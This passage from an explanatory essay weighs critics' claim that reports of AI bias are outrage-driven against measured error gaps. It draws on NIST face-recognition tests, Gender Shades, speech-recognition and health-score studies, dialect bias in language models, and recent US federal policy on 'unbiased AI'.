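# Are reports of AI bias driven by outrage? Weighing the charge against measured performance gaps

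## What a performance gap is, and what critics say about reports of it

Many AI systems make more mistakes for some demographic groups than for others, and a measured difference of this kind is called a performance gap. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have reported such gaps in software that matches faces, screens job applicants or predicts who will reoffend. Critics respond that many of these reports are exaggerated, rely on old data or are meant to make people angry. The outrage charge is the strong form of this criticism, that reports of AI bias come from moral anger, or are meant to provoke it, and are not based on sound evidence.

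In a typical exchange from October 2023, the news site Axios ran the headline "Study: Some AI chatbots provide racist health info". The study, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023), put nine medical questions to four chatbots and checked the answers for discredited ideas about race. Within days the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, replied in *Unpacking the Bias in Claims of AI Bias* (2023) that readers should not take such studies at face value because they are "designed to grab headlines". Nobody had compared how often the chatbots erred for different groups of patients, so strictly speaking the exchange was not about a performance gap. Both sides still used the word "bias", and much of the wider dispute comes from how much that word covers.

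### Two kinds of error

Face-comparison software reports whether two photographs match, and it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. The same terms apply to any system that sorts cases into positive and negative. For example, a medical program produces a false positive when it flags a healthy patient and a false negative when it misses a sick one.

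Each kind of error has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator. The false positive rate is the share of cases that should be negative which the system marks positive. The false negative rate is the share of cases that should be positive which the system misses. Here are some invented counts for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of photographs showing different people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
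| Pairs wrongly matched | 10 | 50 |
| **False positive rate** | **0.1%** | **0.5%** |
| Pairs of photographs showing the same person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs wrongly missed | 20 | 30 |
| **False negative rate** | **2%** | **3%** |

The absolute gap is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The relative gap is one rate divided by the other. For false positives, the absolute gap is 0.4 points and the relative gap is a factor of 5. For false negatives, they are 1 point and a factor of 1.5. A writer who compares absolute gaps will therefore conclude that false negatives are the bigger problem, while a writer who compares relative gaps will conclude that false positives are, and both calculations are correct. A writer who combines all the errors and reports accuracy gets 99.7% for group A and 99.3% for group B, and may find no gap worth reporting.

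Real figures show the same pattern. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, a summary of US government test results, reports that many algorithms have false positive rates more than 100 times higher for one demographic group than for another, though the absolute difference is often less than 1%. An honest headline could use either number. The ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall, while the absolute gap multiplied by the number of comparisons gives the number of extra errors. A gap of 0.4 points means 4 additional false matches in a thousand comparisons and 4,000 in a million.

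The type of error a report refers to matters at least as much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face software that developers submit to it, and its largest study of demographic differences covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photographs. In that study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. They complained that academic papers and press coverage discuss "accuracy" without specifying the type of error. Because the gaps between groups differ so much between the two error types, this omission can change the whole finding.

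### What a threshold does

Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition* that the system's owner chooses the threshold to carry out a policy.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches between strangers but increases misses, because two photographs of the same person can also score low if the person has aged or the light was bad. In the invented example, a higher threshold might cut the false matches from 10 and 50 to 2 and 10, and raise the misses from 20 and 30 to 40 and 60. Lowering it would do the reverse. Better software makes fewer errors of one kind for the same number of the other, but no threshold eliminates both as long as the scores of strangers overlap with the scores of true pairs.

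Developers choose their own scales for the score, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that a score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the software is 80% sure.

A deployed system normally applies one threshold to everybody, because it cannot adjust the threshold according to who is in the photograph. A gap arises if the software gives pairs of strangers from group B slightly higher scores than pairs of strangers from group A, because more of the B pairs then cross the threshold. Group B may suffer more false matches and, for the same reason, fewer misses. Grother and colleagues point out that a difference in scores matters only when it moves a score across the threshold. They also fault most academic studies for comparing groups at equal false positive rates, when systems in the field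 run at equal thresholds. Holding that rate equal hides differences in false positives, which turned out to be the largest gap.

### Kinds of face software

Facial recognition compares two images to determine whether they show the same person. The program has no built-in information about any particular person. Facial analysis estimates an attribute, such as gender, age or emotion, from a face. A gender classifier, for example, assigns a single image to one of the categories its makers gave it. Because the two work differently, a high error rate in one is weak evidence about the other.

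People often confuse facial analysis with facial recognition. According to Grother and colleagues, much of the debate about biased face recognition cited two studies that found poor results for black women in gender classification but did not test recognition. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition*, pointed out that a magazine had presented an audit of emotion-reading software as an audit of facial recognition. Specialists have also blurred the terms. The 2019 NIST study used "face analysis" as an umbrella term that included recognition, and NIST ran its tests of both under a single name until July 2023.

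Face recognition takes two forms. One-to-one matching, or verification, checks whether someone is a particular person, such as the owner of a phone. One-to-many matching, or identification, searches a database for anyone who resembles the face in a photograph. Identification is harder because every entry in the database is another chance for error.

A false match rate for single comparisons should not be read as the rate for searches, because a small gap per comparison can become a large gap per search. For the comparison of groups in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute set each algorithm's threshold to produce 3 false matches in every 100,000 one-to-one comparisons overall. If a search consists of 10,000 such comparisons, all with people of the same sex, age and origin as the person in the photograph, who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match at that rate is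 about 26%. For a group with five times the false match rate, it is about 78%. The gap grows from 0.012 percentage points per comparison to about 52 points per search, while the ratio falls from 5 to 3. NIST notes that not all search software works this way, and Grother and colleagues found some search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives.

The make-up of the database also affects error rates. In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more opportunities to confuse them. NIST cautions against applying such results to other databases.

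In many police investigations, the software applies no threshold. It returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, for a human examiner to review. Every search for a person who is not in the database therefore yields 50 wrong candidates, whatever group the person belongs to. Grother and colleagues call differences in the software's false positive rate "immaterial" for such searches and focus instead on the examiner, whose accuracy may vary with the race and sex of the faces.

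An error does not always hurt the person in the photograph. A false negative on a phone means its owner has to try again. In a check for visa fraud, a false negative lets the fraudster through, and a false positive can lead to an accusation against an innocent applicant.

### Four things "bias" can mean

Suppose a good test confirms that a program errs more often on group B than on group A. Someone who calls the program biased may be asserting any of the following:

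1. The error rates differ.
2. The difference has a technical cause.
3. The difference is unfair.
4. Someone is prejudiced.

Counting is enough to show that the rates differ. NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" for such a difference because "bias" already has too many meanings across fields.

The 2019 study measured gaps but did not investigate their causes. Later material from NIST suggests some: a camera that underexposes dark skin, or isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people, raises the false negative rate, and too few faces from one group in the training data can raise that group's false positive rate.

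Whether a performance gap is unfair is a moral or legal judgement that counting errors cannot settle. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the evaluation of that fact. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London's distinction between statistical, legal and moral bias, and notes that one kind can occur without the others. Data can be statistically accurate and still lead to unjust decisions if the society they describe treated people unjustly.

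Finally, prejudice is an attitude people hold, and statistical bias can occur without any "prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent", as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. US discrimination law also recognizes that harm can occur without prejudice. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a group. A court can find disparate impact without finding that anyone was prejudiced.

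In ordinary use, people often don't separate the four. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes, which covers nearly all of them. Politicians combine them too. The American Spectator's *Facial Recognition Technology Is Not Racist* quotes Representative Rashida Tlaib, who wanted to ban federal use of "racist, faulty" facial recognition, and calls it a falsehood that the technology is racist. Even if it isn't racist, it could still be faulty. In a single sentence, *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, grants that many of the algorithms NIST tested "displayed some bias" and accuses news outlets and activists of having "misleadingly concluded" that such systems are racist. The sentence is consistent if "bias" refers to error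 rates and "racist" to something worse, but it will confuse readers who don't separate the two. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes exchanges between AI researchers and social scientists as acrimonious, with each side talking past the other.

Some scholars doubt that bias in software can be separated from the society around it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes research that takes this view. One of its cases is an algorithm at the Austrian public employment service, where "gender bias" meant both a statistical error and the amplification of existing discrimination. It is reasonable to look beyond error rates, but researchers still need to measure them, because anyone who claims that software amplifies discrimination has to show what the software does.

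### What the outrage charge contains

The charge is a bundle too, and it holds at least five claims.

One criticism is that the people behind a report had a bad motive, either to get attention or to win a political victory. The think tank's remark about headlines is an example. Another is in Biometric Update's *Corsight’s Porter calls out ‘clickbait’ biometric bias claims*, where Tony Porter, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner working for a face-recognition company, objects to a magazine story about a wrongful arrest.

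Another criticism is that the test was unsound. The Foundation for American Innovation calls studies of this type "often incredibly shoddy". In *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), the Security Industry Association, a trade body, disputes the threshold that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used in its test of Amazon's face-matching software. It separately dismisses a much-cited 2012 study involving FBI researchers because the algorithms in it are "now-obsolete".

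Critics also argue that a gap may be real but does no harm, because it is too small to matter, human checks catch the errors, or the blame for what went wrong lies elsewhere. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in a case that involved face recognition, the city's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", as the Bipartisan Policy Center recounts.

Critics' last claim is that performance gaps are easy to fix. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, traces most of the disparities to "a couple of technical issues". The Heritage Foundation's *Addressing Legitimate Concerns About Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies* proposes using existing federal tests to minimise any bias.

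Critics seldom separate the motives behind a report from its method. ITIF's *Banning Police Use of Facial Recognition Would Undercut Public Safety* (2018) suggests in one passage that the ACLU may have withheld its data because publication could undermine its case, and then asks whether the ACLU chose the right measure. The question about method doesn't depend on the guess about motive, and it would be just as good if the ACLU had published everything.

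Each of the five claims can be true while the others are false, so each has to be examined separately. A campaign group that wants coverage can run a sound test, and a careful laboratory can publish figures that the next software release makes obsolete. A well-measured gap can be harmless, and a harmful one can be easy to fix. Some of the claims are also in tension, since a critic who promises an easy fix concedes that there is something to fix, while a critic who rejects the test does not.

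## The case that reports of AI bias are overstated

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency and assistant secretary of homeland security, makes the fullest version of the critics' case. In a February 2022 article on the legal site Lawfare, he accepted that face recognition used to work less well on women and minorities. But he objected that journalists, academics and politicians had called this racism, had kept doing so after the software improved, and had done damage as a result.

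### Baker's argument

Baker begins with a 2012 study involving FBI researchers. The best commercial systems in it matched faces successfully about 94.5% of the time for men, white people or the middle-aged, compared with 91.7% for the young, 89.5% for women and 88.7% for black people. The miss rate for black people was therefore 11.3%, roughly double the 5.5% for the favoured groups. According to Baker, these numbers led people to believe that the technology is irretrievably racist, which kept them from noticing later progress. He argues that people expect the next version of an inaccurate program to do better, but don't expect this of a program they think is racist, since racism "is rarely cured by a few technical tweaks".

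Baker thinks face recognition needed tweaks. He blames two of the causes that NIST has also suggested, too few minority faces in the training data and poor exposure of darker skin. Algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces, probably because they were trained on more of them. Developers can add faces to the training data, and camera operators can fix the lighting. Baker's main evidence that this worked comes from US Customs and Border Protection, which compares travellers with their passport photographs. The agency reported that its error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019, when it was lower than the rate for men. The agency does not record race, so it used citizenship as a stand-in and found a "negligible" effect. But citizenship cannot distinguish black Americans from white Americans, the comparison at the centre of the American debate.

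Baker then asks whom the remaining errors hurt. At an airport, a false match helps an impostor, and a false "no match" sends an honest traveller to an officer who checks the passport and asks a few questions. Baker says very few innocent people have been arrested because of a false match, the outcome people fear. He adds that the 2012 study gave no reason to expect such arrests, because it found that systems were more likely to miss black faces, and a miss does not lead police to a suspect. To address any remaining risk, he proposes that investigators confirm a match by eye before relying on it.

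Baker weighs these modest harms against the consequences of what he calls a moral panic. At least five states and many cities had banned or restricted official use of face recognition. IBM had dropped its research, Facebook had ended its most prominent use of the technology, and Microsoft and Amazon had suspended sales to police. He writes that this left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian companies, which took the top six places in a 2019 NIST test.

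Baker is right about what the 2012 study measured, but by 2022 it was no longer the main evidence. The biggest gaps in NIST's 2019 study were in false matches, the kind of error that can lead to a wrongful arrest. Baker cites other NIST tests but never mentions that study. He also assumes that software reports a match only when it is highly probable, often 95%. This misreads similarity scores as probabilities and ignores the many police searches that use no threshold.

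The market argument relies on withdrawals that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon announced in June 2020, which cannot explain a ranking from 2019. Baker cites a second ranking, from December 2021, in which Chinese and Russian companies again did best, but this suggests they led both before and after the withdrawals. A ranking by accuracy is also a poor guide to which companies sell the most.

### The comparison with drugs

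Baker compares any gap that survives every improvement to a drug that works a bit better in men than in women. Nobody bans such a drug as sexist. Doctors ignore a small difference or prescribe women a different dose. Even a drug that causes birth defects stays on sale, with strict controls and a prominent warning.

This argument has considerable merit, because people can act on a performance gap without deciding whether anyone was prejudiced. If a doctor learns that a drug is weaker in women, the useful response is to prescribe it differently. Calling the manufacturer a bigot would not help patients. Similarly, a police force that knows its software produces more false matches among black women can raise the threshold, require other evidence before an arrest or buy a better product.

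But the doctor can change the dose only because somebody tested the drug on women, counted their results separately and told her. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring companies to break down their safety and effectiveness data by sex, age and race when they apply to sell a new drug. The warnings Baker mentions depend on such data. Developers of face recognition, by contrast, submit their algorithms to NIST voluntarily, so a buyer may have no results by group. Much of what bias researchers ask for is testing by group and publishing the results before sale, so on this point the comparison with medicine supports them more than it supports Baker. He reasonably complains that they rarely ask whether a gap causes harm, but in medicine too, differences between groups have to be measured before doctors can adjust for them.

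A patient takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, but someone whose photograph comes up in a police search has not agreed to it and may never find out.

### Critics in and around the industry

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, used the 2019 NIST data that Baker left out. It focused on leading products (ten algorithms that search databases and 17 that compare pairs of photographs) and found small differences between groups. It acknowledged that most of the algorithms NIST tested did better on men and on lighter skin, but argued that governments should use only the best ones. That is sound advice for buyers, but it doesn't show which algorithms police forces have bought.

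ITIF also argues that ratios can mislead. One company's algorithm wrongly matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but the rate for those women was still barely more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Law enforcement ran 25,102 searches on San Diego's mugshot database in 2018. Assuming half were for people in the database, ITIF estimated that a top algorithm would have produced 13 false matches and 33 misses. The estimate also assumes photographs as good as NIST's and a threshold that allows one false match per thousand searches for people not in the database. How serious 13 wrong leads a year would be depends on what the police do with them.

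The Security Industry Association is harsher. On a page last updated in July 2026, it calls the evidence that opponents cite most "irrelevant, obsolete, nonscientific or misrepresented". It first criticizes *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the gender-classification studies that people mistake for tests of face recognition. The association blames visa fraud for the false-match gaps in NIST's 2019 study. If one man applies for visas under two names, the records list him as two men, so NIST counts an error when the software correctly matches his photographs. The association says this happened especially with applications from Somalia, and that NIST has since excluded them. Fraud may well explain the Somali figures, but it cannot explain ITIF's example of the American Indian women, because their photographs were US mugshots, which the association itself considers reliable.

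It also reports that in NIST's mugshot tests of June 2026, each of the top 100 algorithms was over 99.5% accurate for black and white men and women, and nearly all were least accurate for white men. These accuracy figures count only missed matches, not the false matches that can lead to false arrests.

As chief privacy officer at the face-recognition company Corsight, Tony Porter called a Wired article about the arrest of Alonzo Sawyer clickbait. Police in the Baltimore area arrested Sawyer in spring 2022 on suspicion of assaulting a bus driver, after face recognition returned him as a possible match and his former parole officer said the suspect looked like him. Sawyer was taller than the suspect and differed in several other features. The article mentioned the technology's history of misidentifying people with darker skin. In remarks quoted by Biometric Update, Porter blamed the police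 and compared the criticism to blaming an umbrella for wet hair. Biometric Update added that Wired had cited coverage of NIST's 2019 results without mentioning the later update.

Porter's employer had a stake in the argument, which is a reason to check his claims. He was partly right, since the police could have measured Sawyer's height. But the same facts count against Baker's remedy, because a person who knew Sawyer looked at the picture and agreed with the software. Porter also pointed out that the best developers reach 99.8% accuracy in national tests, but that overall figure does not show how the errors are divided between groups.

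### "Pseudo AI bias"

In *Pseudo AI Bias* (2022), the education researchers Zhai and Krajcik extend the argument beyond face analysis. They worry that exaggerated fear of AI will keep its benefits from the people who already get least from new technology. They define bias as a systematic error that tends to favour or disfavour someone, and describe three kinds of false alarm.

Zhai and Krajcik attribute some overstated reports of AI bias to misunderstanding. In 2015 photo software labelled two black people as gorillas. Zhai and Krajcik find this deplorable, but say that a single case cannot show that an error happens systematically to a group. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool because it favoured men. They argue that nobody can say how far the tool's choices departed from the right ones without knowing who applied and who was qualified. They also include the dispute over COMPAS, a program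 that predicts reoffending, where they think people confused bias with fairness.

Zhai and Krajcik use "pseudo-mechanical bias" to mean problems that come from how people use a program. One example is a risk score that hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. Its makers had trained it on past medical spending, and black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so the score understated how ill they were. Zhai and Krajcik blame doctors for treating a score based on spending as a measure of sickness.

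The remaining kind comes from expecting too much of software. Software judged an online beauty contest and chose 44 winners, nearly all of them white. The argument is that people disagree about beauty, so nobody should expect a program to satisfy everyone.

The warning about single incidents is correct, and Zhai and Krajcik sensibly treat such incidents as a reason to test for bias. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Missing data about Amazon's applicants leaves the question open but doesn't show that the bias was imaginary. Zhai and Krajcik also don't mention that, according to the Reuters report they rely on, the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

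Some of the cases Zhai and Krajcik call false alarms fit their own definition of bias. In a chest X-ray study they cite, software was consistently better at finding a collapsed lung in men, no matter how the researchers changed the training images, partly because breasts obscure the organs. That is a systematic error that disfavours women. Zhai and Krajcik say users should have known the software's limits, but that only shifts the blame to users, and the women still get worse diagnoses. They also report that the bias in the hospital score fell when the program was trained to predict something else, so the fault lay at least partly in its design. They end by granting that real AI bias needs attention, and recommend training for users and regular monitoring.

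### How the argument reached federal policy

In 2025 the suspicion that research on AI bias is politically motivated entered US federal policy. A January executive order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST then changed the agreement that outside scientists sign to work with its AI Safety Institute. The earlier version had encouraged them to look for discrimination in model outputs. Smith (2025), citing Wired in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, reports that the new version told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and that NIST removed "AI fairness" from its list of expected skills. Smith, who directs a responsible-AI initiative at Berkeley, argues that calling fairness research ideological is itself an ideological stance.

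The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* went further, telling agencies to buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. The critics have a point here, because overcorrecting for bias can make a system less accurate. Another example, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, involves unequal treatment. The order gives no error rate for any of its examples.

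The White House budget director turned the order into purchasing rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias tests the vendors ran themselves, and suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one method. Hickok (2026) criticised the rules for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves. Agencies are putting into effect the rules, which lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers model contract language in October 2026 and reminded them that compliance is mandatory.

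"Bias" in these rules mostly means political slant. A face-matching program could produce five times as many false matches for one group than for another without breaking the rules, which don't automatically cover it because it isn't a language model.

A different set of federal rules does cover face matching in law enforcement. An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget classes AI as "high-impact" if it serves as a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or safety, and presumes that face matching in law enforcement qualifies. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its effect on civil rights and keep monitoring it, or else stop using it. The rules allow waivers, and an agency that treats a match only as a lead could argue that the match isn't a principal basis for its decisions. Still, Vought's memo tells agencies to keep following the rules. Some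 research on bias also continues at NIST. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, lists a task group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" in NIST's renamed AI consortium.

The administration has also tried to stop others from acting on bias. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement saying that Colorado's AI law appeared to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological ends. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the commission would use its powers against deceptive practices to pursue companies that distort output towards undisclosed goals. Tech Policy Press points out that the Colorado law, since repealed and replaced, required protection against algorithmic discrimination and did not expressly require any ideological bias. The State Attorneys General (2026) who responded to the proposal objected that models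 are not inherently unbiased. Only measurement can show whether a correction makes output more accurate, because the model erred more often about one group, or less accurate, because the model was already right and a law demanded equal results anyway.

The latest changes concern schools. In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating disparate impact on students as discrimination (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On December 3 it withdrew 118 guidance documents, including one on AI bias (Klein, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, 2026). It called the documents "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and said it wanted to curb federal micromanagement (Modan, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*, 2026). These reasons concern what Washington should tell schools to do, and don't address whether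 any classroom software makes more mistakes about some pupils than others.

### Which claims data can test

Most of the critics' claims about software can be checked. Testing whether the gaps have nearly closed requires counting both kinds of error, by group, in the products agencies use. Testing Baker's belief that the remaining errors rarely hurt anyone requires counting the people wrongly stopped or arrested after a match, including those no journalist heard about. His trust in human checks can be tested by measuring how often reviewers reject wrong matches. Complaints that a study tested the wrong kind of software, or that an article cited old results, can be checked by reading the study or article.

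Error rates can't confirm claims about motive. The Security Industry Association says the ACLU's test of Amazon's software was "clearly performed and interpreted to provide a desired result". ITIF suspects that opponents who won't say how accurate the technology must be "oppose it for other reasons". Internal emails or unpublished results might support these suspicions. "Clickbait" is mostly a complaint about tone, so it can fairly describe an article whose facts are all correct.

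"Moral panic" is partly a comment on tone, but it also implies that the alarm was out of proportion to the danger. That claim can be tested, and Baker would be wrong about that if false matches led to many more arrests than he supposed.

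## The case that the gaps are real and the charge evades them

On 21 March 2025 more than 200 researchers published *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, a response to the suspicion that research on AI bias is political. They said that AI "can exacerbate bias and discrimination in society" and called on governments to identify and reduce the harm. They wrote that thousands of studies over the past decade had shown how biased systems can violate people's rights, even when the people who make and use them mean well.

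Everyone who signed has a PhD or is affiliated with an academic institution. The list includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Gary Marcus, both known for debunking inflated claims about the technology. Others, including Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Allison Koenecke, led some of the best-known studies in the field, so they were partly vouching for their own work.

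The signatories gave no error rates and named no systems. Their central claim, that AI "can" make discrimination worse, is modest, since a single well-documented case would prove it. Even Baker could agree with much of it. As evidence of the thousands of studies, they cite a chart in another paper. A much longer footnote lists governments that have taken the problem seriously, including the first Trump administration, which in 2020 made fairness and non-discrimination a principle for regulating AI. The footnote is good evidence that both parties have worried about bias, but it doesn't show how large any gap is or whether it still exists.

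Three signatories explained their reasons to Hendrix (2025), in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell said they had written the letter for people who need to defend the subject, for example on a grant panel or before state legislators. Emma Pierson of Berkeley said concern about bias is not partisan, and counted chatbots' bias against conservatives as part of the same problem.

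Smith, who also signed, argued that calling fairness research ideological is itself ideological. She gave the practical reason that software has a fault that needs fixing if it works worse for some people. She is right about the measurements, since an error rate is the same whoever counts the errors. Her argument is weaker on the decisions around them, because researchers use their values when they choose which groups to compare and what to recommend. Critics can fairly call some of those choices political.

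### Faces and voices

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs were about 80% and 86% light-skinned, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru split the scale in the middle into lighter and darker. The programs made these errors:

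| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the top row would not guess that IBM's program got one darker-skinned woman in three wrong.

To check whether the African portraits were worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the 437 members of parliament included both skin groups and had consistent portraits. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and Microsoft's program made no mistakes on anyone else. Skin colour can't be the whole explanation, because Face++ classified nearly all the darker-skinned men correctly. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training photographs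 may have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of looking male or female.

These results are out of date. The test took place in April and May 2017, and repeat audits have since found that the three vendors cut their errors. The test also did not measure how well software matches faces. Buolamwini and Gebru called for separate tests of matching, although they made it easy to think theirs had covered it by opening with the example of a person wrongly accused of a crime after a misidentification.

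Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran a similar comparison on speech-to-text programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They took 2,141 short clips from recorded interviews with 73 black Americans and another 2,141 from interviews with 42 white Americans, matched for the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip. They calculated each clip's word error rate, the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words the person said. The average was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five programs made nearly twice as many errors on black speakers as on white speakers.

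The average error rate understates the practical difference. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, 23% of the black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. The programs' vocabularies covered 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. Publicly available language models, which predict the next word in a sentence, did so slightly better for the black speakers. But when black and white speakers said exactly the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a", the software still made about twice as many errors on the black speakers. The problem therefore lay in how the programs processed sound, probably because their makers had trained them on too few recordings of black people.

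Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that their white speakers all lived in California and their black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap could be regional. Their results for Rochester, New York, suggest that dialect matters more than race itself. The black speakers there used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. The programs tested are also at least six years old, so the error rates of 0.35 and 0.19 can't be treated as current.

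### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the hospital risk score that Zhai and Krajcik counted as a false alarm. The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At that cut-off, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

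The software did not use race, and it was good at predicting costs, as its makers intended. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses.

To estimate the effect of removing the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The change was smaller when they trained actual replacement software. The highest-risk group was 14.1% black with a program that predicted cost and 26.7% black with one that predicted chronic illness. That is still nearly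 double, and it is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

The study also tests the idea that people will catch software's mistakes. For many patients below the automatic cut-off, the hospital sent the scores to their doctors, who could recommend the patients for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from each level of the score, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each level would have raised it to 26.9%. The doctors' judgement made little difference, whereas changing what the software predicted made a large one. This counts against Zhai and Krajcik's explanation, which blamed doctors for misreading the score.

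### Dialects and chatbots

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on messages in ten varieties of English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies, 879 examples in all, on five-point scales. Compared with its replies to standard American and British English, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties, which included Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension.

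However, raters found the replies to non-American varieties about 10% more respectful, and replies to African American English showed no more stereotyping than replies to standard English.

These ratings are people's impressions, so they are harder to interpret than counts of wrong words. Also, the standard American and British messages were Reddit posts, while the Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican ones were personal letters and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the kind of message rather than the dialect.

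When Fleisig and colleagues asked both models to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4 understood the messages better but produced more stereotypes. The gap in stereotyping between standard and other varieties narrowed only because stereotyping increased more in the replies to standard English, so a reporter who looked only at the gap would have mistaken the change for progress.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of mismatched messages by pairing sentences in seven dialects, including Bavarian, with versions in standard German. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and the same bias appeared when the models had to make decisions. The bias was stronger when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the text was written in one, which was surprising because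 earlier researchers had found little bias when a prompt named a group openly. The study is good evidence that prejudice against dialect speakers persisted in the language models of 2025, but it measured stereotypes, so it can't show that the models misunderstand dialect speakers more often.

### Three arguments against the charge

Bias researchers can reply that others can check a measurement, whatever its author felt. Koenecke and colleagues put their data and code online, so a sceptic can recount the errors. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release patients' records, but they published their code with an artificial dataset. If anger had led either team to miscount, a critic could find the mistake. This reply is weaker when outsiders can't access the software, because a company can replace a program at any time, and then nobody outside can repeat the original test.

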